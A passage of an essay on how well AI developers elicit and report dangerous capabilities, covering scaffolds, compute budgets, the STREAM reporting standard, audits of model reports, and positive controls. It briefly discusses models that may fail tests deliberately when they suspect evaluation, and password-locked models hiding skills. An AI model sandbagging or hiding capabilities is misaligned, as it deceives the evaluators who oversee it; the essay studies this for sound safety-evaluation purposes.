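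A larger budget doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score in AISI's study levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, a higher budget improved results unevenly on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and did not meaningfully improve them on defensive tasks.

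Studies of other agent tasks disagree on whether longer runs keep improving results. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that they stopped helping ten leading models after a certain point. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though ever more slowly. Beyond a certain length, starting a fresh attempt improved the result more than continuing the old one. Testers with a fixed budget could therefore miss a success by using all of it on one long run.

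### One model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, scores how efficiently a model finishes the games compared with people. ARC Prize keeps its scaffold, which it calls a harness, simple so that every developer's model faces the same conditions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company's staff because the model had already finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the test harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped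 the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI was testing its own model and wanted a high score, so it had a strong reason to run the test properly. A developer testing for a dangerous capability has an interest in a low score. If its model scored 13.3% on a hacking test because the scaffold kept erasing the model's reasoning, the developer would have less reason to question the result.

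ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In addition to its Standard harness, it used what it calls a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of September 2026 for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of them were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
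|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually compare each harness's best score, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. The harnesses' scores differed by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. The 99.9% score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score. On the Standard harness, low effort scored worse than none, so a tester who compared only those two settings might have concluded that letting the model think made it perform worse.

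OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported Astra's score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's own launch coverage had done. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored far higher than Sol in both comparisons, but the popular one combined the gain from the harness with the gain from the model.

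ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a claim about attackers, since OpenAI offers those features to any programmer who pays for access. The puzzles don't involve hacking or biology, so the 37 points can't be applied to a test of either.

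### Scaffolds that made little difference

METR has looked for a large scaffold effect and not found one. People often suspect that its time horizons are too low because it uses general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's usual scaffolds with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code, from 8 million tokens to 32 million, hardly changed the horizon.

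This is good evidence that METR had not missed an easy improvement for those two models, though their horizons could still be longer. Companies design these products for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR's researcher thought small changes to the products, such as a prompt telling the model not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

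*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that a given model's pass rate varied little across several scaffolds, by 0 to 8 percentage points, while the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Such differences in efficiency can affect scores when a test has a time limit.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scaffolds and time limits can affect scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The gaps had arisen mostly because the models worked more slowly with Terminus-2, and over half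 of all failed attempts under the standard limits ran out of time.

They also found failures that no elicitation could have prevented. Twenty-eight of the tasks had faults, and repairs, mainly to the marking program, raised the success rate on five of them from 15% or less to more than 50%. The models had often solved these tasks already, but the program had rejected valid answers.

Some well-known techniques can lower a score. Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers usually helps, but Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* recounts that Google's PaLM often did worse that way than when it answered directly. Testers who want to improve elicitation therefore have to try several methods and keep the best one, since adding every recommended technique may make the result worse.

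### Whether the gap is shrinking

Better models may need less help, because a model that plans its own work and notices its own mistakes shouldn't need a scaffold to do these things. METR's results with Claude Code and Codex fit this idea.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a prediction, stated in advance, that the strongest models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another made the model write a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

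The prediction failed because the gap between the best and worst scaffolds did not shrink steadily as models became more capable. After Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 3 points on the easier questions but 28 points on the harder ones. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps of around 20 points on both. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, had gaps of 4 and 6 points.

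The study has weaknesses. Starace worked alone, ran all the models with their reasoning mode off to save money, and gave the simplest scaffold different tools from the other two. When he counted the attempts affected by the fault as failures, the 28-point gap fell to 14. The best of three scores can never be lower than the worst, so chance alone will produce some gap. But the results count against any confident claim that scaffolds no longer matter for strong models.

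In cyber tests, by contrast, AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from the same increase in computing budget, so a fixed budget hides more of what newer models can do. This conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to. METR quadrupled the budget for one model, on mostly software tasks, and started from 8 million tokens, by which point the easy gains may have been over. AISI's gains on software tasks, about 25%, came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

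A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that elicitation matters most when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to use Naptime's tools, so the scaffold barely helped it, while GPT-4 Turbo was just strong enough to benefit greatly. Opus 4.7 could answer GAIA's easier questions with any of the scaffolds, but needed a good one for the harder questions. On any one test, the gap between good and poor elicitation would grow as models improve, then shrink once the test becomes easy for them. GPT-5.5's small gaps on both levels don't fit this pattern well, and nobody has tested the explanation properly. If this explanation is right, developers should expect large gaps where they most want to claim that a model lacks a capability, because those claims concern tasks that the latest model can almost do.

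### No known typical gap

The measured differences range from no detectable change in METR's comparison to 95 points between Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo and the model's best score with Naptime. An average of these would mean very little. Stein-Perlman describes his own examples as "cherry-picked", and a two-point difference would not have become well known. Researchers also differ in how much elicitation they normally use. Starace cites an earlier estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, but a tester who already used close to the high level would have had little to gain.

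Studies that chose their scaffolds and tasks before anyone knew the results are the least open to this objection. Starace's gaps range from 3 to 28 points. Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier work on Terminal-Bench in which the choice of scaffold mattered less, on average, than the choice of model, but they found a 20-point gap themselves, so a scaffold can matter much more in a particular case than it does on average. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, puzzles and general questions. There seems to be no comparable public measurement for biological weapons, and the typical gap for dangerous-capability tests as a whole is not known.

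Cyber is the one dangerous area where a reader can roughly correct a reported test result. If a developer reported that its model failed with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's figures would suggest that 20 times as many tokens might let a recent model handle tasks about six times as long. The developer in the invented report withheld its computing budget, so its reader can't make even that correction.

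## What readers need to know about elicitation and what developers publish

The developer in the invented report withheld other details besides the computing budget. These would also help a reader estimate the test's sensitivity, which is its chance of detecting a capability that the model has. Some details are much more useful than others, but no single one is enough to determine the sensitivity.

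### What each detail tells a reader

Readers first need to know which version of the model the testers used. Developers sometimes test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before it is finished. If the finished model is stronger, a checkpoint's failure is weaker evidence about the released product. While OpenAI was preparing to release its model o3 in 2025, a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, and OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute unless the company runs the same test on both versions and publishes the difference.

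Readers also need to know which safeguards were active, because a refusal can look like an inability to do the task. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, an early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A reader who knew only the model's name could not tell which result to expect.

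Removing the safeguards doesn't always give the highest score. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them. The fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing may also make it slightly worse at the task, so testers who want the model's best performance have to try both versions.

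How testers arrived at a prompt matters more than its exact wording. Adding a single sentence to the prompt greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime, and a team that tried several prompts would have had a fair chance of finding a similar sentence. If a developer reports that its testers tried 30 prompts on practice tasks and kept the best, readers can assume the test was more sensitive than if the testers had written one prompt and never revised it.

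The list of tools shows whether the model could check its own work. A model that can run an exploit and read the error message can correct its mistakes, while one that has to write the exploit without running it can't. An expert can learn most of what she needs to know about a public scaffold from its name. With a private scaffold, she would want to know what it does when the record of the work gets too long for the model's context window, since ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on that.

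The number of attempts is easy to publish and can matter a lot. Suppose a capable model has a 1% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks on any given attempt. If it tries each task once, it will score zero about two times in three. If it makes ten independent attempts at each task, it will score zero less than 2% of the time.

Token and time limits are most informative when they are reported with the number of attempts that reached them. If 35 of 40 attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens, the score mostly reflects the limit. If the model always stopped on its own long before the limit, a larger budget probably would not have helped, although a prompt telling it to keep going might have.

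Readers can use staff time to compare the testers with the attackers they stand in for. The example text in STREAM describes an elicitation team of six researchers working full-time for eight weeks, or 48 person-weeks. The two hypothetical programmers with six months have about 52, but they could spend all of it on one attack, while the six researchers had to cover all the company's in-house tests. Long hours don't prove skill. A very low total is more informative, because a good scaffold takes more than an afternoon to build and debug.

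The most direct evidence comes from people who have read the transcripts of failed attempts. They can see whether the model misunderstood the exploit or failed for an avoidable reason, such as a tool crashing, the marking program rejecting a correct answer, or the model giving up after ten minutes. If the testers found avoidable failures in 60 of 200 transcripts, a reader has reason to suspect that the set-up hid some of the model's ability. If they found two and fixed the cause, the reader can be more confident in the score.

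Transcripts may also show that the model suspected it was being tested, in which case it might have failed deliberately. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same model with stricter safeguards) expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

### Why "custom fine-tuning" says little

Developers can truthfully use the phrase "custom fine-tuning" for very different kinds of training. One developer might train its model on 2,000 polite answers to alarming requests, which would get the model to attempt the test's tasks instead of refusing but would teach it nothing about breaking into networks. Another might train its model on 20,000 expert solutions to tasks like those in the test, which would probably give the test a much higher sensitivity. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar point, which they credit to Steven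 Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. They want developers to specify the type of data and the training method.

Even with a description of the data, a reader can't tell whether the training worked. The developer could have used a bad setting or low-quality solutions and ended up with a model no better than before. If the developer also reported that the model's score on easier, unseen tasks had risen from, say, 38% to 57%, the reader would know that the training had improved the relevant skill and that the model still could not do the 40 tasks.

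### STREAM's criteria for elicitation

McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew up STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The first version covers question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology, though they expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. Three criteria concern elicitation:

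| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how much these differ in capability from the released model |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try; where relevant, how far refusals affected the result |
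| Elicitation methods | A list covering prompts, ways of sampling answers, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | The same methods in a high degree of detail, including the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed the prompts, examples if possible, limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings |

Developers may leave out sensitive details if an outside body vouches for the work. STREAM also has criteria beyond elicitation that would help the reader of a negative finding, including criteria that cover the number of runs and whether the testers repeated the test under different conditions. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard method, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A reader who sees all three scores knows that the first was well below what the model could do, and that more effort might raise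 the score further.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. A developer could prompt the model once per task, give it no tools and stop it after a few thousand tokens, and still earn full credit for its elicitation methods by describing all of this precisely. Readers would at least learn that the test's sensitivity was very low. STREAM's example text includes staff hours and a review of transcripts for spurious failures, but its criterion on elicitation methods requires neither. Developers should report them anyway, because they may be the two most useful details for judging a score of zero.

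### The invented report with its elicitation included

The developer in the invented report could meet the three criteria by adding the following text:

> We ran all 40 tasks on two versions of the model. The first is identical to the one we are releasing, with every safeguard active. We trained the second on 2,000 examples so that it would stop refusing, and switched off its content filters. It scored 3 points lower on a public programming test, so this training may have reduced its skill. The released version refused 31 tasks, and two engineers spent 60 hours trying to get round the refusals and succeeded on 22. The second version refused none. Both versions worked on a Linux computer with a command line, Python, a debugger and common network-scanning programs, but no internet access. We used the ReAct agent from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, and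 added a file in which the model could keep notes. We tried 35 prompts on ten practice tasks and kept the best, which begins: "You control one computer on a test network. Write a plan before you act, and revise it whenever a step fails." Each version made 20 attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens and 24 hours per attempt, at a temperature of 1.0. We counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. We then fine-tuned the second version on 3,000 solutions to hacking puzzles by professional security testers, which raised its score on 50 unseen puzzles from 38% to 57%. We repeated the 40 tasks with the same limits, and it solved none. Five engineers worked on elicitation for nine weeks. They read 200 transcripts of failed attempts and found 14 in which a tool had crashed. We fixed the fault and ran every task again, and the score was still 0 of 40.

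(Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.) This text is less than a page long and contains little that would help an attacker, because the quoted prompt is generic and any security tester already has the tools.

A reader can now compare the testers with the two programmers. The testers put in 45 person-weeks, slightly less than the programmers would, but they had a version of the model that never refused and a set of professional solutions to train on. If she had put the chance of a broken set-up at 30%, these details might lower it to 5%. With this many attempts, nearly all her remaining doubt comes from the chance that the set-up was broken. If she gave even odds that the model had the capability before seeing the results, her estimate after seeing them would therefore be about 5% instead of about 23%.

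Those percentages are guesses, and she still has to trust that the developer described its work honestly. Different details might have raised her estimate. If the developer had disclosed that the model had one attempt per task and no debugger, she would have concluded that the zero meant very little.

### What three model reports disclosed in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed then available.

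For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion and recorded their reasons. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then discussed the judgements, settled most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results.

The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The companies omitted different things. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two companies reported.

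No report gave full details of elicitation. This seems to be one of seven criteria, out of the 23 that Reed and colleagues counted, for which no report met even the minimum. A report fails the minimum if it omits a single required item, so the companies may still have disclosed a good deal. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports contain some basic information about elicitation. They suggest that developers may withhold the rest because it could help attackers or because it is commercially valuable.

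None of the reports stated concrete falsification conditions either, meaning results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a decision. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Without such conditions, a reader of the invented report can't tell whether a score of 5, 15 or 30 out of 40 would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues ask only that developers indicate in advance what evidence would suggest a substantially higher risk, not that they adopt binding rules.

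One of their examples shows how the format of a test can hide a difference between two models. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, models have to work out what went wrong in laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

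OpenAI had disclosed the format, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI's readers had no way of knowing that the easier version might not distinguish the two models. So a reader can know exactly what the testers did and still misjudge the test's sensitivity, unless someone has also tried another method.

The audit covers only three reports, one area of risk and one kind of test, and its authors helped write the standard they applied. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

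### Stein-Perlman's and Adler's criticisms

Stein-Perlman, who cites the RE-Bench discrepancy as an example of poor elicitation, also criticises what the companies published in 2025. He says that outsiders can't see most of the elicitation, and that what they can see is sometimes good but often poor. His main objection is that the companies seldom explain why their results show that a model is safe.

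He points out that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth, yet OpenAI did not explain how it concluded that the model was below its threshold. For cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models had not solved enough professional-level hacking puzzles. But one of the models had solved 70%, and OpenAI did not say what score would be dangerous. Google DeepMind based its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological capabilities partly on six multiple-choice tests, without a human comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to those results, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others.

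Better elicitation wouldn't answer this objection, because a developer can't use high scores to rule out a capability. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but accepts that better elicitation would take more resources.

Adler (2025), in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, criticises the companies for not testing versions they have specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. He argues that they therefore underestimate the risks. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and he found limited evidence in its published reports that it was running them. A commenter on his post objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people later build better scaffolds. The reply is that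 companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test even those.

The Financial Times reported similar concerns. According to The Decoder, it found that OpenAI had done its customised testing only on older, less capable models. In its report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI did not reply to Adler's post, but it told the newspaper that there was no standard requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods transparently. Its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

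Adler's complaint was that OpenAI had set itself a requirement to fine-tune and that readers could not see whether it was meeting it, though OpenAI is right that no standard required this. CyberScoop reports that he made a similar point publicly when OpenAI later dropped the commitment. He accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary and thought removing a commitment was better than ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away.

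### Disclosure in academic papers

Researchers outside the companies often disclose no more about their methods than the companies do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. These are academic papers on subjects such as medicine, law and education, not safety reports, and the researchers had no dangerous capability to hide.

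Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which lets them think at length before answering and can greatly change the result. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on such models (111 of 524) said whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% said whether the model had any. Papers described their prompting strategy much more often (71.9%). Only 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied to their model, though this rose from 0.60% for 2023 papers to 3.00% for 2026 papers.

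Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the full text of only about a quarter of the papers and used language models to classify most of them, so the percentages are approximate. The two researchers also illustrate why several small omissions can matter. If the effects of nine settings multiply, a model retains 63% of its best performance when each setting reduces it by 5%, and 39% when each reduces it by 10%. In practice the settings interact, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

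### Model reports from late 2026

In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities". CB-2 is the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic supports the claim in the executive summary by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

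The claim about Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on the earlier claim about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made "with some uncertainty". If the testers used similar methods on both models, they may have missed the same things in Opus 5.5 that they missed in Mythos 5.1.

The reasons in the summary concern the model's weaknesses rather than the testers' effort, although a summary wouldn't be expected to include details such as token limits. For some other tests, Anthropic's summary mentions the model version or safeguards. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. It used a variant with reduced safety training to test whether the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

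Anthropic also states in the summary that Opus 5.5 is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The doubling is close to a falsification condition, because evidence could later show that the pace exceeded it. But this is useful only if someone can measure the pace accurately. METR's later estimate for a different model was about 1.9 times but could be as high as 3, according to thezvi, a range that includes values above and below a doubling.

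In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests that the company used to assess this threshold in their own section, separate from tests that it ran only for information. It also divides the biology tests into a section for High and another for Critical. Readers can therefore see which of the model's failures the decision depends on.

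OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High but not Critical in biology, and SecureBio's account of its tests on Astra adds some details about elicitation. The variants SecureBio tested came from the same checkpoint. One had no biological filters outside the model, another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full safeguards of the released product. SecureBio also published a technical report with its methods and limitations. These details cover much of the information to report under STREAM about versions and safeguards, but they come from an outside tester and concern Astra, while the claim about self-improvement concerns Sol.

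In its report on Mythos 5.2, also from November, Anthropic was unusually frank about one test's sensitivity. As quoted by thezvi, it disclosed that the teams of specialists, whose submissions scored low for feasibility, had "significant operational issues" caused by particular products and the use of tools, and "not necessarily attributable to model capability". Some of the low scores may therefore have come from the set-up. Anthropic also described failures that sound more like the model's own, such as overestimating how original a minor variation was. The disclosure weakens the negative finding but makes the report more believable, since a developer that wanted only to reassure people would have left it out.

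### Whether reporting has improved since 2025

Reporting has improved in some respects. OpenAI used the single-answer virology test for o3, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a version in which the model may have to select several answers. The 80% mark for High capability on OpenAI's test of hazardous biological knowledge is now public, whereas Reed and colleagues described such thresholds as internal. In October 2025, they also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

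Other evidence is less encouraging. Thezvi could not tell what score would have placed Mythos 5.2 at CB-2. Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about unclear thresholds a year earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how openly developers describe their models in general. No published audit seems to have applied STREAM to the reports of late 2026, so it isn't known whether developers have become more open about their prompts, budgets and staff time.

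## Supporting a negative claim when the methods stay private

Publishing some elicitation details could do real harm, and these are often the details that would best show how hard the testers tried. A developer that keeps them private can still support a claim that its model lacks a capability, but it must give readers another reason to believe its test would have found that capability.

### What secrecy protects

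The most serious reason for secrecy is that good elicitation methods can help attackers. To test a model properly, a team may collect thousands of expert solutions to dangerous tasks and find reliable ways around the model's safeguards. Anyone who obtained these could use them on any capable model whose weights are public, and the developer could not take them back. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that publishing everything about a misuse test would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from each detail before releasing it, since a specialist may reconstruct a method from a partial description.

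Test questions need protection for a different reason. Once they are on the internet, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Developers can also generate new training data that resembles the published questions, so the Canadian guidance concludes that evaluators must hold back a large part of a test. Leaked questions mostly cause false positives, where a model appears to have a capability it lacks, but they could also hide a capability, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse only those.

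The third reason for withholding methods is to protect trade secrets. Testers may fine-tune a model with the same methods the company uses to build its products, and competitors would learn a lot from a full description. This is a legitimate interest, but it protects the company rather than the public, and a reader can still give less weight to the company's claim that the model lacks the capability because the methods are secret.

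None of these reasons justifies withholding numbers such as token limits, attempts per task and staff hours. Hazardous datasets, unpublished test questions and working ways around safeguards should stay private. Some details are harder to classify. For example, an attacker who learned that one kind of training data doubled a model's score would know what to collect. For hazardous datasets, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators publish how they built and checked the data, along with general facts about it and possibly some artificial examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and the developer might need the full findings to fix its model.

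### Whether methods that failed are safer to publish

Developers seem to have less reason to keep their elicitation methods secret when the methods fail than when they succeed. Publishing a prompt that made the model write a working exploit gives everyone the exploit, while publishing prompts that achieved nothing on 40 tasks tells attackers what doesn't work. If this is right, developers can safely publish their methods when elicitation fails, which is when readers most need to see them.

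This is true of weak methods, such as typing in each task once, but much less true of strong ones. A method that fails with one model may work with the next. The Naptime scaffold, for example, hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score. Someone who had tried it only on the older model might have judged it a harmless failure and published it.

Publishing a method can also undermine the claim it was meant to support. The developer in the invented report might claim that two programmers with $50,000 and six months could not get its model to do the tasks, partly because they would lack 3,000 professional solutions to train it on and a scaffold that took weeks to build. If the developer publishes both, the programmers can start where the testers stopped. The model would still fail at first, but they could use all their money and time to try to improve on the testers'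 results.

Even when the finding is negative, the methods may have stopped the model from refusing and improved its skill considerably without taking it past the threshold, and they might take a stronger model past it. Better elicitation makes a model's failure stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, but also makes the methods more dangerous to publish. So developers can safely publish their methods mainly when those methods were weak and the failure is therefore poor evidence.

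### Attestation by an outside body

McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the model report.

The value of such a statement depends on what the outside body judged. If it confirms only that it has seen the methods, readers learn only that they exist. If it states that two of its staff read 150 transcripts of failed attempts and think the testers did at least as well as the two programmers would have, readers learn something about the test's sensitivity without learning the methods.

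The outside body can be wrong, and it sees only what the developer shows it. It may also hesitate to criticise a developer that pays it or could deny it future access, which is why the Canadian guidance asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Readers would also want to know whether the body has ever refused to endorse a test, because its approval is weak evidence if it approves clumsy work nearly as often as skilful work.

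### Outside access and repeated tests

Outsiders can find out more by testing the model themselves than by reading about the developer's tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. Testers with black-box access can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets testers inspect the whole model and fine-tune it. More access should reduce false negatives, in which tests miss a dangerous capability.

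Even black-box access can be quite informative if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse and lets testers read its reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from an inability. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for, among other cases, models whose release depends on the test results. That would include any model that a developer releases because of an inability claim.

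In practice, outside testers usually get much less. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that finds nothing in five days has shown little about what an attacker could do in six months. Companies worry that testers with deep access could leak dangerous information or carry know-how to a competitor they also test. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms.

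A second team can also repeat the developer's test with its own prompts and scaffold. If the model scores zero again, a flaw in the developer's set-up becomes a less likely explanation. But independent repetition is rare even for ordinary tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 100,000 published results on 635 tests of AI models. For 98.2% of model and test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

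The differences don't show which team was right, and organisations may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they doubt. Still, someone who has seen only one company's score should not be surprised if another team gets a different one. Repeating a test is also a poor check if the second team has to use the public version of the model with its filters on.

### Positive controls

Testers can check whether a test is able to detect a capability by running it on a positive control, meaning something that should pass. The best control is a model known to have the capability. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of High in AI self-improvement but places the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at High, so it could use Astra as the control. If Astra succeeds with the same prompts, scaffold and budget that Sol had when it failed, a crashing tool or a faulty marking program is unlikely to explain Sol's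 failure. The prompts might still suit Astra better than Sol, since elicitation methods transfer poorly between models.

For some dangerous capabilities, no model that has them exists, and nobody should build one just to check a test. Testers can use a harmless task of similar difficulty instead. A developer that claims its model can't plan the production of a pathogen could use the same scaffold to test whether it can plan the production of an industrial enzyme. If the model does this well, the scaffold can evidently handle long biological plans. If it fails, testers still can't tell whether the model or the scaffold is at fault.

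However, the more closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, the harder it is to believe that a model can do the first and not the second. A model that plans enzyme production expertly may be closer to planning pathogen production than its score on the dangerous task suggests. A good harmless control should therefore need the same tools and as many steps, but not the specialist skill that the developer claims the model lacks.

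Testers can also plant a capability and try to recover it, as Greenblatt and Roger did with their password-locked models. Suppose one team trains models to hide 20 harmless skills, and a second team recovers 18 of them without knowing the passwords. The second team's sensitivity for such skills is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. That estimate could be too high for a dangerous capability that nobody planted.

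A developer can report any of these results without revealing a prompt or a dataset, so secrecy doesn't explain the lack of published positive controls that Kaur noticed.

### Safety margins and conditions stated in advance

A developer can allow for elicitation it may have missed by setting its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. A somewhat insensitive test may then be good enough, although the lower threshold doesn't make the test more sensitive.

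Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for such margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They rated the safety policies of twelve developers, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and nobody can check how far a model is below a threshold that vague.

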